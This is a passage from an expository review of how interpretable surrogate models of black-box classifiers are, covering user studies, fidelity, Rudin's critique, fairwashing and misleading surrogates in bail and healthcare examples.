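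The grading also favored the set. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough BMI satisfies one of the printed set's rules for lung cancer and one for diabetes, so the label depends on the tie-break. A strictly correct description of either disease would have to include the tie-break, but the published grading guidelines don't cover tie-breaks or default labels. In the list, the order of the rules settles the same kind of conflict, and students who ignored that order got the answer wrong.

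The times and word counts for descriptions come from very few answers. Two graders agreed on 84 of the 94 descriptions (89.36%), and the researchers dropped the other ten. If half of the remaining 84 were based on the list, only about seven of those were correct, and the average of 397 seconds comes from those seven. The difference in accuracy is more reliable because it is 64 percentage points, and each group's standard error is only 6.

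### The study behind BETA and MUSE

Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues tested surrogates of the five-layer black-box network that predicts depression. They randomly assigned each of 33 participants a surrogate made by BETA, IDS or BDL and asked five questions about it. For one question, they described a 65-year-old woman and asked, "can you be absolutely sure that this patient is Healthy?" Participants who answered no had to say what else must be true of her for the surrogate to label her healthy. Lakkaraju and colleagues report the same results for MUSE.

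| Surrogate | Participants | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETA/MUSE | 33 across these three groups | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| IDS | | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| BDL | | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| BETA/MUSE, customized | 11 | 98.3% | 78.3 |

The groups' accuracy differed by only a few answers. If the first three groups had 11 people each, each group gave 55 answers, and about 52, 49 and 46 were correct, respectively. Even a gap as large as the one between BETA and BDL would occur by chance about one time in eight, assuming that every answer was independent. The differences in time are much larger, but neither paper gives standard errors for them.

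The bigger problem is that neither paper reports how many rules the participants saw, or whether the surrogates had the same length or fidelity. BETA's faster times could be due to length if its surrogate was much shorter, but they would be evidence for the two-level format if all three surrogates were equally long. The sample question may also have suited BETA, whose printed surrogate has rules that apply only to women aged 50 or over.

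For the customized version, the researchers showed 11 people the same five questions, each with a surrogate whose subspace descriptors used the features in that question. The average time to answer fell by half. This suggests that readers save time when they can go straight to the relevant rules, however many rules there are in total. But the researchers had already matched the features to each question. A doctor would have to choose them herself and then wait for a new surrogate.

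Lakkaraju and colleagues also planned to compare MUSE with LIME in this way, but their first test subjects found the questions almost impossible to answer with LIME because it doesn't show where each local model applies. The researchers instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. MUSE was designed to answer this kind of question, and the comparison didn't measure how accurately or quickly people read its explanations.

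### A large tree against a short list

Bastani and colleagues found that the longer model can be easier to read. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed each, in random order, two surrogates of the random forest that predicts diabetes risk. One was an extracted tree with 31 nodes, 15 of them tests, and the other was a rule list with eight conditional lines, nine predicates and a final "else". On five questions about each surrogate, the students were at least as accurate with the tree, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

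The list was especially hard on a question about its conditional structure. The question asked what else a reader must know to assess patients aged 41 to 52 who take arthritis medication. The list begins as follows:

- If age is below 41, then low risk;
- else if the patient takes medication for moderate or severe pain, then high risk;
- else if the patient takes arthritis medication, then low risk.

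Only the pain medication matters, since every patient in the question who does not take it gets a label from the third line, which makes the later lines about cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure irrelevant. About 30 students (65%) answered correctly, compared with about 42 (91%) on the corresponding question about the tree.

However, the two questions differed, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves. The one about the tree concerned patients over 50 with high cholesterol and a normal preoperative exam. The study also does not report reading times. The students may have needed longer for the tree, although the researchers told them to skip any question they could not answer in about two minutes.

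A second part of the study compared a 15-node tree for the cart-and-pole controller with a four-rule decision set from IDS. The students again did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant. The comparison is weak evidence about decision sets because the instructions said to use the topmost rule when several applied, so the students were in effect reading a decision list without the word "else". The answer to one of the three questions depended on this order, since the cart's velocity satisfied a rule for "left" and its position satisfied a rule for "right". IDS breaks such ties by F1 score, not by order.

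### Reading the surrogate and predicting the black box

A student who reads a surrogate perfectly can still be wrong about the black box, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether the correct answers about each surrogate were also true of the forest. For a question about a label, they estimated which label the forest gives most often to patients who fit the description. For a question about an intervention, such as quitting smoking, they estimated how the forest's average prediction changes when that feature changes. They left out the question about missing information. All four of the tree's remaining answers were true of the forest, as were three of the list's four. For the controller, all the answers matched for both surrogates. A difference of one question is too small to rank the surrogates, but students who read the list correctly would have learned something false about the forest.

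Reading accuracy and fidelity can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose a surrogate with two labels agrees with the black box on 80% of patients, and a reader's mistakes are unrelated to the surrogate's. Someone who reads the surrogate's label correctly 94.5% of the time will predict the black box correctly for

0.945 × 0.8 + 0.055 × 0.2 = 76.7%

of patients. (The second term counts the cases in which two mistakes cancel out.) With a reading accuracy of 89.2%, the result is 73.5%, so a gap of 5.3 points in reading shrinks to 3.2 points in prediction. The second reader would catch up if the surrogate's fidelity were about 4 points higher. A few extra rules may be worth some reading errors if they raise fidelity enough.

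Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, directly tested how well people could predict the black box's output. An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction. When its conditions hold, the black box almost always gives the same label (at least 95% of the time in their experiments). The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. On each of two data sets, the students saw ten of the black box's predictions and then predicted its output for new people, first without explanations, then after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. The explanations came from either LIME or the anchor method. The students were to answer only if they felt very confident.

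| Data | Explanations seen | Share answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Adult (income) | Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 |
| Adult (income) | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 |
| Released prisoners (rearrest) | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Released prisoners (rearrest) | Two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 |
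| Released prisoners (rearrest) | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 |

The LIME and anchor explanations were similar in size, with at most five terms for LIME and one to five for anchors, but the students were faster with anchors. Checking whether a few conditions hold is probably quicker than adding up weights, so counting a condition and a weight equally leaves out part of the effort of using an explanation.

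The accuracy results are more mixed. On the income data, LIME's users answered more often and were slightly more accurate on the cases they answered. On the rearrest data, multiplying the two percentages suggests that students with two anchors correctly predicted about 43% of all cases, compared with 53% with no explanation. But their confident mistakes fell from about 11% of all cases to 2%. The anchors mainly helped them recognize when they did not know the answer. A global surrogate labels every case, so it would not help in this way unless it also showed where it was unreliable.

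Ribeiro and colleagues also asked the 26 students for their opinions. Of these, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more accurate with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but did better with anchors. People can misjudge which explanation they understand best, which is another reason not to rely on the survey in which all 12 people chose MUSE.

### Experiments that vary one feature of the rules

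None of these studies can isolate the effect of the number of rules, because the models also differed in format, rule length or content. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote decision sets by hand to vary these features separately. The rules described which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so participants could not use what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long.

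The table shows how much time each change added, estimated from correct answers only. A "concept" is a combination of conditions that the reader must evaluate before using it elsewhere in the rules.

| Change | Range tested | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2 to 5 terms | 2.4 | 1.6 |
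| One more concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines | Separate or built in | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both medicine and food, but the effect of repeated conditions was not significant for either. For lines and output terms, the paper's text reports a significant effect only for food, but its table shows one only for medicine.

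People were faster when the full combination of conditions stayed inside the rules, even though giving a concept a name and its own line makes the other lines shorter. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports earlier experiments of this kind, also found that people seemed to prefer one complex line to several simple ones that build on each other. Methods that shorten rules by introducing intermediate terms may therefore make them harder to understand. This concern may not apply to the descriptors in a two-level decision set, which stand directly above their rules and don't have to be looked up by name.

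The type of question affected response time more than the number of lines did. In the medicine experiment on length, participants took 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one symptom would alter the verdict on a recommendation than to choose a suitable medicine themselves. Eight extra lines added less than half that time.

None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but longer rule sets could still cause mistakes. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably slowed down when the rules were harder. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and no rule set had more than ten main lines.

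Other studies have had mixed results. In one, people found it harder to predict the output of a house-price model when the explanation was longer. In two others, larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

Format can also matter more than size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting a classifier. According to Lage and colleagues, people working on credit scoring preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. A decision table shows the label for each combination of conditions. The earlier classifier based on age, smoking and exercise needs three predicates as a decision list and eight entries as a full table. Looking up the right entry may still be easier than following a chain of exceptions.

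### Which counts predict reading time or errors

The number of rules only weakly predicts reading time. At the rate Lage and colleagues measured, it would take 60 to 70 extra rules to produce the 71-second difference between BETA and IDS. This is only a rough guide because the two studies asked different kinds of questions, but it suggests that something besides the number of rules slowed the IDS readers. The experiments give no good evidence that a few more rules cause errors, and Bastani and colleagues' students made more mistakes with the shorter model.

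Lage and colleagues' result does not directly support the measure on which MUSE has its clearest advantage, the average number of predicates in a rule's conditions. They lengthened the rules' outputs, not the conditions, because pilot studies suggested that readers skim conditions for the relevant terms but have to read outputs in full. They also did not find that repeating a condition reliably slows readers, so there is little reason to penalize repetition itself heavily.

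The number of predicates needed to answer a particular question fits readers' errors better than the total number of rules does. Readers of decision lists made mistakes when the answer depended on several earlier lines, both in describing diseases and in assessing patients who take arthritis medication. Yu and colleagues' explanation size, which counts the predicates behind each label, comes closer to this number than a rule count does, but it would not cover every task. A doctor who wants to describe everyone labeled "high risk" needs to read more of the model than one who wants to explain a single patient's label, so the best surrogate for one may be a poor choice for the other.

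## What high fidelity does and does not show

Understanding a high-fidelity surrogate does not guarantee understanding the black box, even though the two give the same labels in most cases. The experiments with students show that people misread even short rule sets. Even someone who reads every rule correctly can misunderstand the black box, because its labels differ from the surrogate's in the remaining cases and because two models can give the same labels for different reasons.

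### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%. A reader who doesn't know which cases those are can't rely on the explanation of any particular case. Rudin concludes that such a reader can't trust the black box either.

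Anyone who can run the black box can catch some wrong explanations by comparing its labels with the surrogate's. If the black box labels a patient "high risk" and the surrogate labels her "low risk", the surrogate does not explain that decision. At 90% fidelity, a clinic that displayed both labels would leave a tenth of its decisions unexplained, which is better than explaining them wrongly. But someone who has only the printed rules can't make this check, and matching labels don't prove that the rules give the right reason.

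Rudin also argues that a readable surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary. Much the same is true of a surrogate with nearly perfect fidelity. If a black box classifies 85% of cases correctly and a surrogate matches it on 98%, the surrogate classifies at least 83% correctly. A hospital that replaced the black box with the surrogate would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

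Rudin advises training a readable model on real outcomes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Her claim is most convincing for data with meaningful features, such as age and prior offenses, and she acknowledges that deep learning brings large gains in image recognition.

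However, a defendant or an outside auditor can't replace a classifier that belongs to a company, such as COMPAS. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so it is a black box only because it is a trade secret. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, or at least making organizations report how well readable models do. Either policy would help, but people still need a way to examine the black boxes already in use. Surrogates are one way, though Vidal and Ferry warn that after-the-fact explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

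### The same labels from different features

Suppose a black box flags everyone who lives in district A, and that most people there rent their homes while most people elsewhere own theirs. A surrogate that flags all renters will then agree with the black box on most people.

| Lives in district A | Rents | People | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 485 | flag | flag |
| no | no | 485 | no flag | no flag |
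| yes | no | 15 | flag | no flag |
| no | yes | 15 | no flag | flag |

The surrogate has 97% fidelity, but it uses the wrong feature. If one of the 485 renters in district A moved to another district and kept renting, the black box would stop flagging her, but the surrogate would not. If she bought a home in district A instead, only the surrogate would stop flagging her. The surrogate incorrectly predicts the effect of changing either feature alone for 970 of the 1,000 people.

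Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. In their example, two features always have the same value, the black box uses one and the surrogate uses the other. They also give a bound for imperfect correlations. Let L be the disagreement between the black box and its best surrogate. Let ε_R be the disagreement between the black box and the best black box that avoids certain prohibited features, and let ε_A be the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of a surrogate for that second model. Then some surrogate without the prohibited features disagrees with the original black box on at most

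L + 2ε_R + ε_A

of cases. If the three quantities are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, a surrogate that never mentions race can have at least 95.5% fidelity to a black box that uses it.

Mistaking a surrogate for the black box it approximates can also make the black box look worse than it is. The news organization ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

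An auditor can try to separate correlated features by querying the black box on unusual combinations. If all four combinations in the table were equally common, the surrogate's fidelity would be only 50%. But this test works only if the black box treats unusual queries like ordinary ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased classifier detects unusual queries and routes them to a harmless one. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates this attack to test AXE, a measure of the quality of explanations. AXE always scored the correct explanation, which named the protected feature, above the others. However, the explanations were lists of important features, so the result may not carry over to rule sets.

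Another response is to claim less for the surrogate. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* treats a surrogate as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats a scientific theory, which must fit every observation but need not describe the hidden mechanism behind them. A surrogate with 97% fidelity fails this standard. A single renter outside district A would refute the surrogate in the table and force a revision. However, if the two features always coincided in the data, both rules would pass.

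### Misleading surrogates and trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether high-fidelity surrogates can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 features a model should use to decide who is too risky to release. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

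The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted. It was a readable two-level decision set, so they could show it directly to some students and treat it as a black box for the others. They also adapted MUSE to produce three surrogates of the classifier, which used different features but had almost the same fidelity on held-out data. They showed each of 41 students either the classifier or one surrogate, chosen at random, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

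| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust was 9.8 times as high among students who saw surrogate 3 as among those who saw the classifier itself, although the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations. The ratio is imprecise because the groups were apparently small. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 11 students in the classifier group and 8 of 9 in the surrogate group, and one more student trusting the classifier would have halved the ratio. But a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the effect is well supported for these students and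 this model.

The students were judging the reasons behind the decisions more than the decisions themselves. Surrogate 3 would decide 98.2% of cases as the classifier does, so a student who would deploy one and reject the other is objecting to how the rejected model reaches its labels. The students' explanations also mostly concerned race and gender. Fidelity doesn't measure that, and a reader who saw only the fidelity figures could not have told surrogate 3 from surrogate 2.

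In a follow-up, six other participants could use MUSE to explore several surrogates, including ones with race or gender in the outer if-clauses. Only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that asking specific questions protects people better than reading one fixed explanation, though six people are too few to measure the difference.

Honest explanations can also affect judgments of fairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 crowd workers. The workers considered some styles inherently less fair, while other styles increased their confidence in the algorithm's fairness.

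### Unfair treatment that a surrogate hides

The bail surrogates hid which features the classifier used. A surrogate can also understate how differently a black box treats two groups. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They searched for rule lists that imitated a random forest but had a smaller gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions.

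| Data | Gap in the black box | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by gender) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| ProPublica (rearrest, by race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The income result is more worrying because few readers would be suspicious of a surrogate with 91% fidelity, though many would be at 75%.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide much of a gap between groups. Suppose a black box approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. If a surrogate copies every decision except that it approves 35 of the women the black box rejected, its gap is only 6 points, but its fidelity is still 96.5%.

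*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the test with four data sets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. The surrogates were rule lists, linear models and decision trees. Linear surrogates that showed less than half of the black box's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit defaults and 81% on rearrest.

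Stable fidelity is no evidence that a surrogate can be trusted, because misleading surrogates can have it too. In the larger study, Aïvodji and colleagues found that most of the misleading surrogates did almost as well on new people. The 2019 experiments had given some reason to expect that testing on new people would expose such surrogates, since fidelity was slightly lower on people outside the group for whom the researchers had built the explanation. The misleading surrogates in the larger study also kept their fidelity when the black box changed. One surrogate, built for a neural network, matched it on 95% of people and matched three other classifiers on 93% to 95%.

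*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes two better checks from later research. An auditor can measure how much unfairness varies among surrogates with similar fidelity, since a wide range leaves room to pick a flattering one. Aïvodji and colleagues did this and found a wider range for the income data than for rearrest, which fits the fidelity figures above. The auditor can also compare fidelity between groups. In the example with 35 extra approvals, it is 100% for men and 93% for women. But surrogates built honestly also have uneven errors, and the 2026 paper concludes that no check can eliminate the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a theoretical result that, under natural conditions, an explanation method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one for some data sets and classifiers.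 The survey adds that this doesn't make explanations useless for auditing.

An auditor who can verify a surrogate's fidelity can often measure the black box's approval gap directly. Verifying fidelity requires the black box's labels for a sample of people, and if the sample also records each person's group, those labels are enough to calculate the gap. Fairwashing with this kind of measure therefore works mainly on people who have to take the surrogate and its stated fidelity on trust.

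### Fidelity that differs between groups

Fidelity can be lower for some groups than for others even when nobody intends to mislead. If a surrogate matches the black box for 95% of a majority of 900 people and 74% of a minority of 100, its overall fidelity is 92.9%. A member of the minority who relies on that figure will expect the surrogate to disagree with the black box about one time in 14, but for that group it disagrees about one time in four.

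Rule learners tend to neglect small groups, because a rule for a small group adds as much complexity as any other rule but raises the agreement rate only slightly. Lu and Ester's method, for example, requires each new rule to raise agreement by more than one percentage point, so it would never add a rule that applies only to a group smaller than 1% of the data.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the fidelity of explanations across groups defined by sex or race. They tested four explanation methods, some local and some global, on two kinds of black box, using data on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and rearrest. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. The samples were too small to examine combinations such as sex and race together, so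 they may have missed some of the worst gaps.

They also prove a theorem that links these errors to fairwashing. For each group, subtract the black box's approval rate from the surrogate's. The difference between the two results is exactly the surrogate's error in the approval gap. A surrogate can therefore misstate the gap even when its fidelity is equal for both groups. Suppose it wrongly approves 18 of the 500 women and wrongly rejects 17 of the 500 men. Its fidelity is about 96.5% for each group, but it raises the women's approval rate by 3.6 points and lowers the men's by 3.4, so a true gap of 13 points appears as 6. An auditor needs to know both the number and the direction of the errors in each group.

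Giving more weight to neglected groups when training the surrogate reduced the fidelity gaps between groups on some data sets but didn't remove them. In a simulation of people who rely on such explanations, Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger gaps can make decisions less accurate for one group than for another. They recommend telling users about any gap that remains.

### Fidelity when the data change

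The surrogate that flags renters has 97% fidelity only because 97% of people either rent in district A or own a home elsewhere. If new housing reduced that share to 80%, the surrogate's fidelity would also fall to 80%, although neither model had changed. A surrogate that flagged everyone in district A would still match the black box perfectly.

Such patterns can vary considerably between healthcare providers. Bastani and colleagues found that one provider had recorded "unspecified" high cholesterol for 30% of its patients and "mixed" high cholesterol for 2%, while another had recorded them for 18% and 19%. Some of this difference probably comes from doctors recording the same condition differently. A surrogate whose rules refer to one of these codes could match a black box well at the first provider and poorly at the second.

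In 2020, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani proposed training surrogates to withstand changes in the data. The basic idea of robust training is to choose the surrogate with the highest worst-case fidelity across a set of plausible changes. Suppose one surrogate has 97% fidelity today and 80% after a change, and another has 94% today and 90% after. Robust training would choose the second, even though its fidelity on today's data is three points lower. It protects only against changes like those the researcher included.

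Revising the surrogate after each contradiction, as in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, doesn't require predicting how the data will change, but the surrogate remains wrong until the contradicting case turns up. This approach also assumes that the black box stays fixed, which isn't true of a classifier that its owner regularly retrains.

### What an extracted tree revealed about diabetes

The best argument for surrogates is that they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Bastani and colleagues found one in a decision tree they extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree labeled people "low risk" if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, and "high risk" if they had none.

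A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes. After studying the tree, the physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have recommended ways to reduce their risk of diabetes. Patients who had not seen a doctor might not have known they were at risk.

The researchers tested this explanation separately rather than relying on the tree's fidelity. They confirmed that the pattern was statistically significant in both the patient data and the forest's predictions. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier doctor's visits also had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit, even though people who visit a doctor would be expected to be sicker. This supports the physician's account but doesn't prove it, since the two groups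 may differ in other ways.

If a clinic used the forest to decide who should get preventive care, it could withdraw that care from patients who were at low risk only because they were receiving it. Ranking the features by their overall influence would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern holds only within one group of patients. Abdominal pain, for example, has a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential features.

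Here the surrogate suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers then tested on the black box and the data. A surrogate used this way doesn't have to be right about every case, because a wrong hypothesis takes some time to test but doesn't become a conclusion. This method misses problems that never appear in the rules.

A readable model trained on the real outcomes might have revealed the same pattern, since the pattern was in the data. The forest also predicted real diagnoses poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so there may have been little reason to prefer it to a readable model. But Rudin herself grants that surrogates can expose errors of this kind. She describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She writes that a readable model would have revealed the mistake, and so would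 "even an explainable model".
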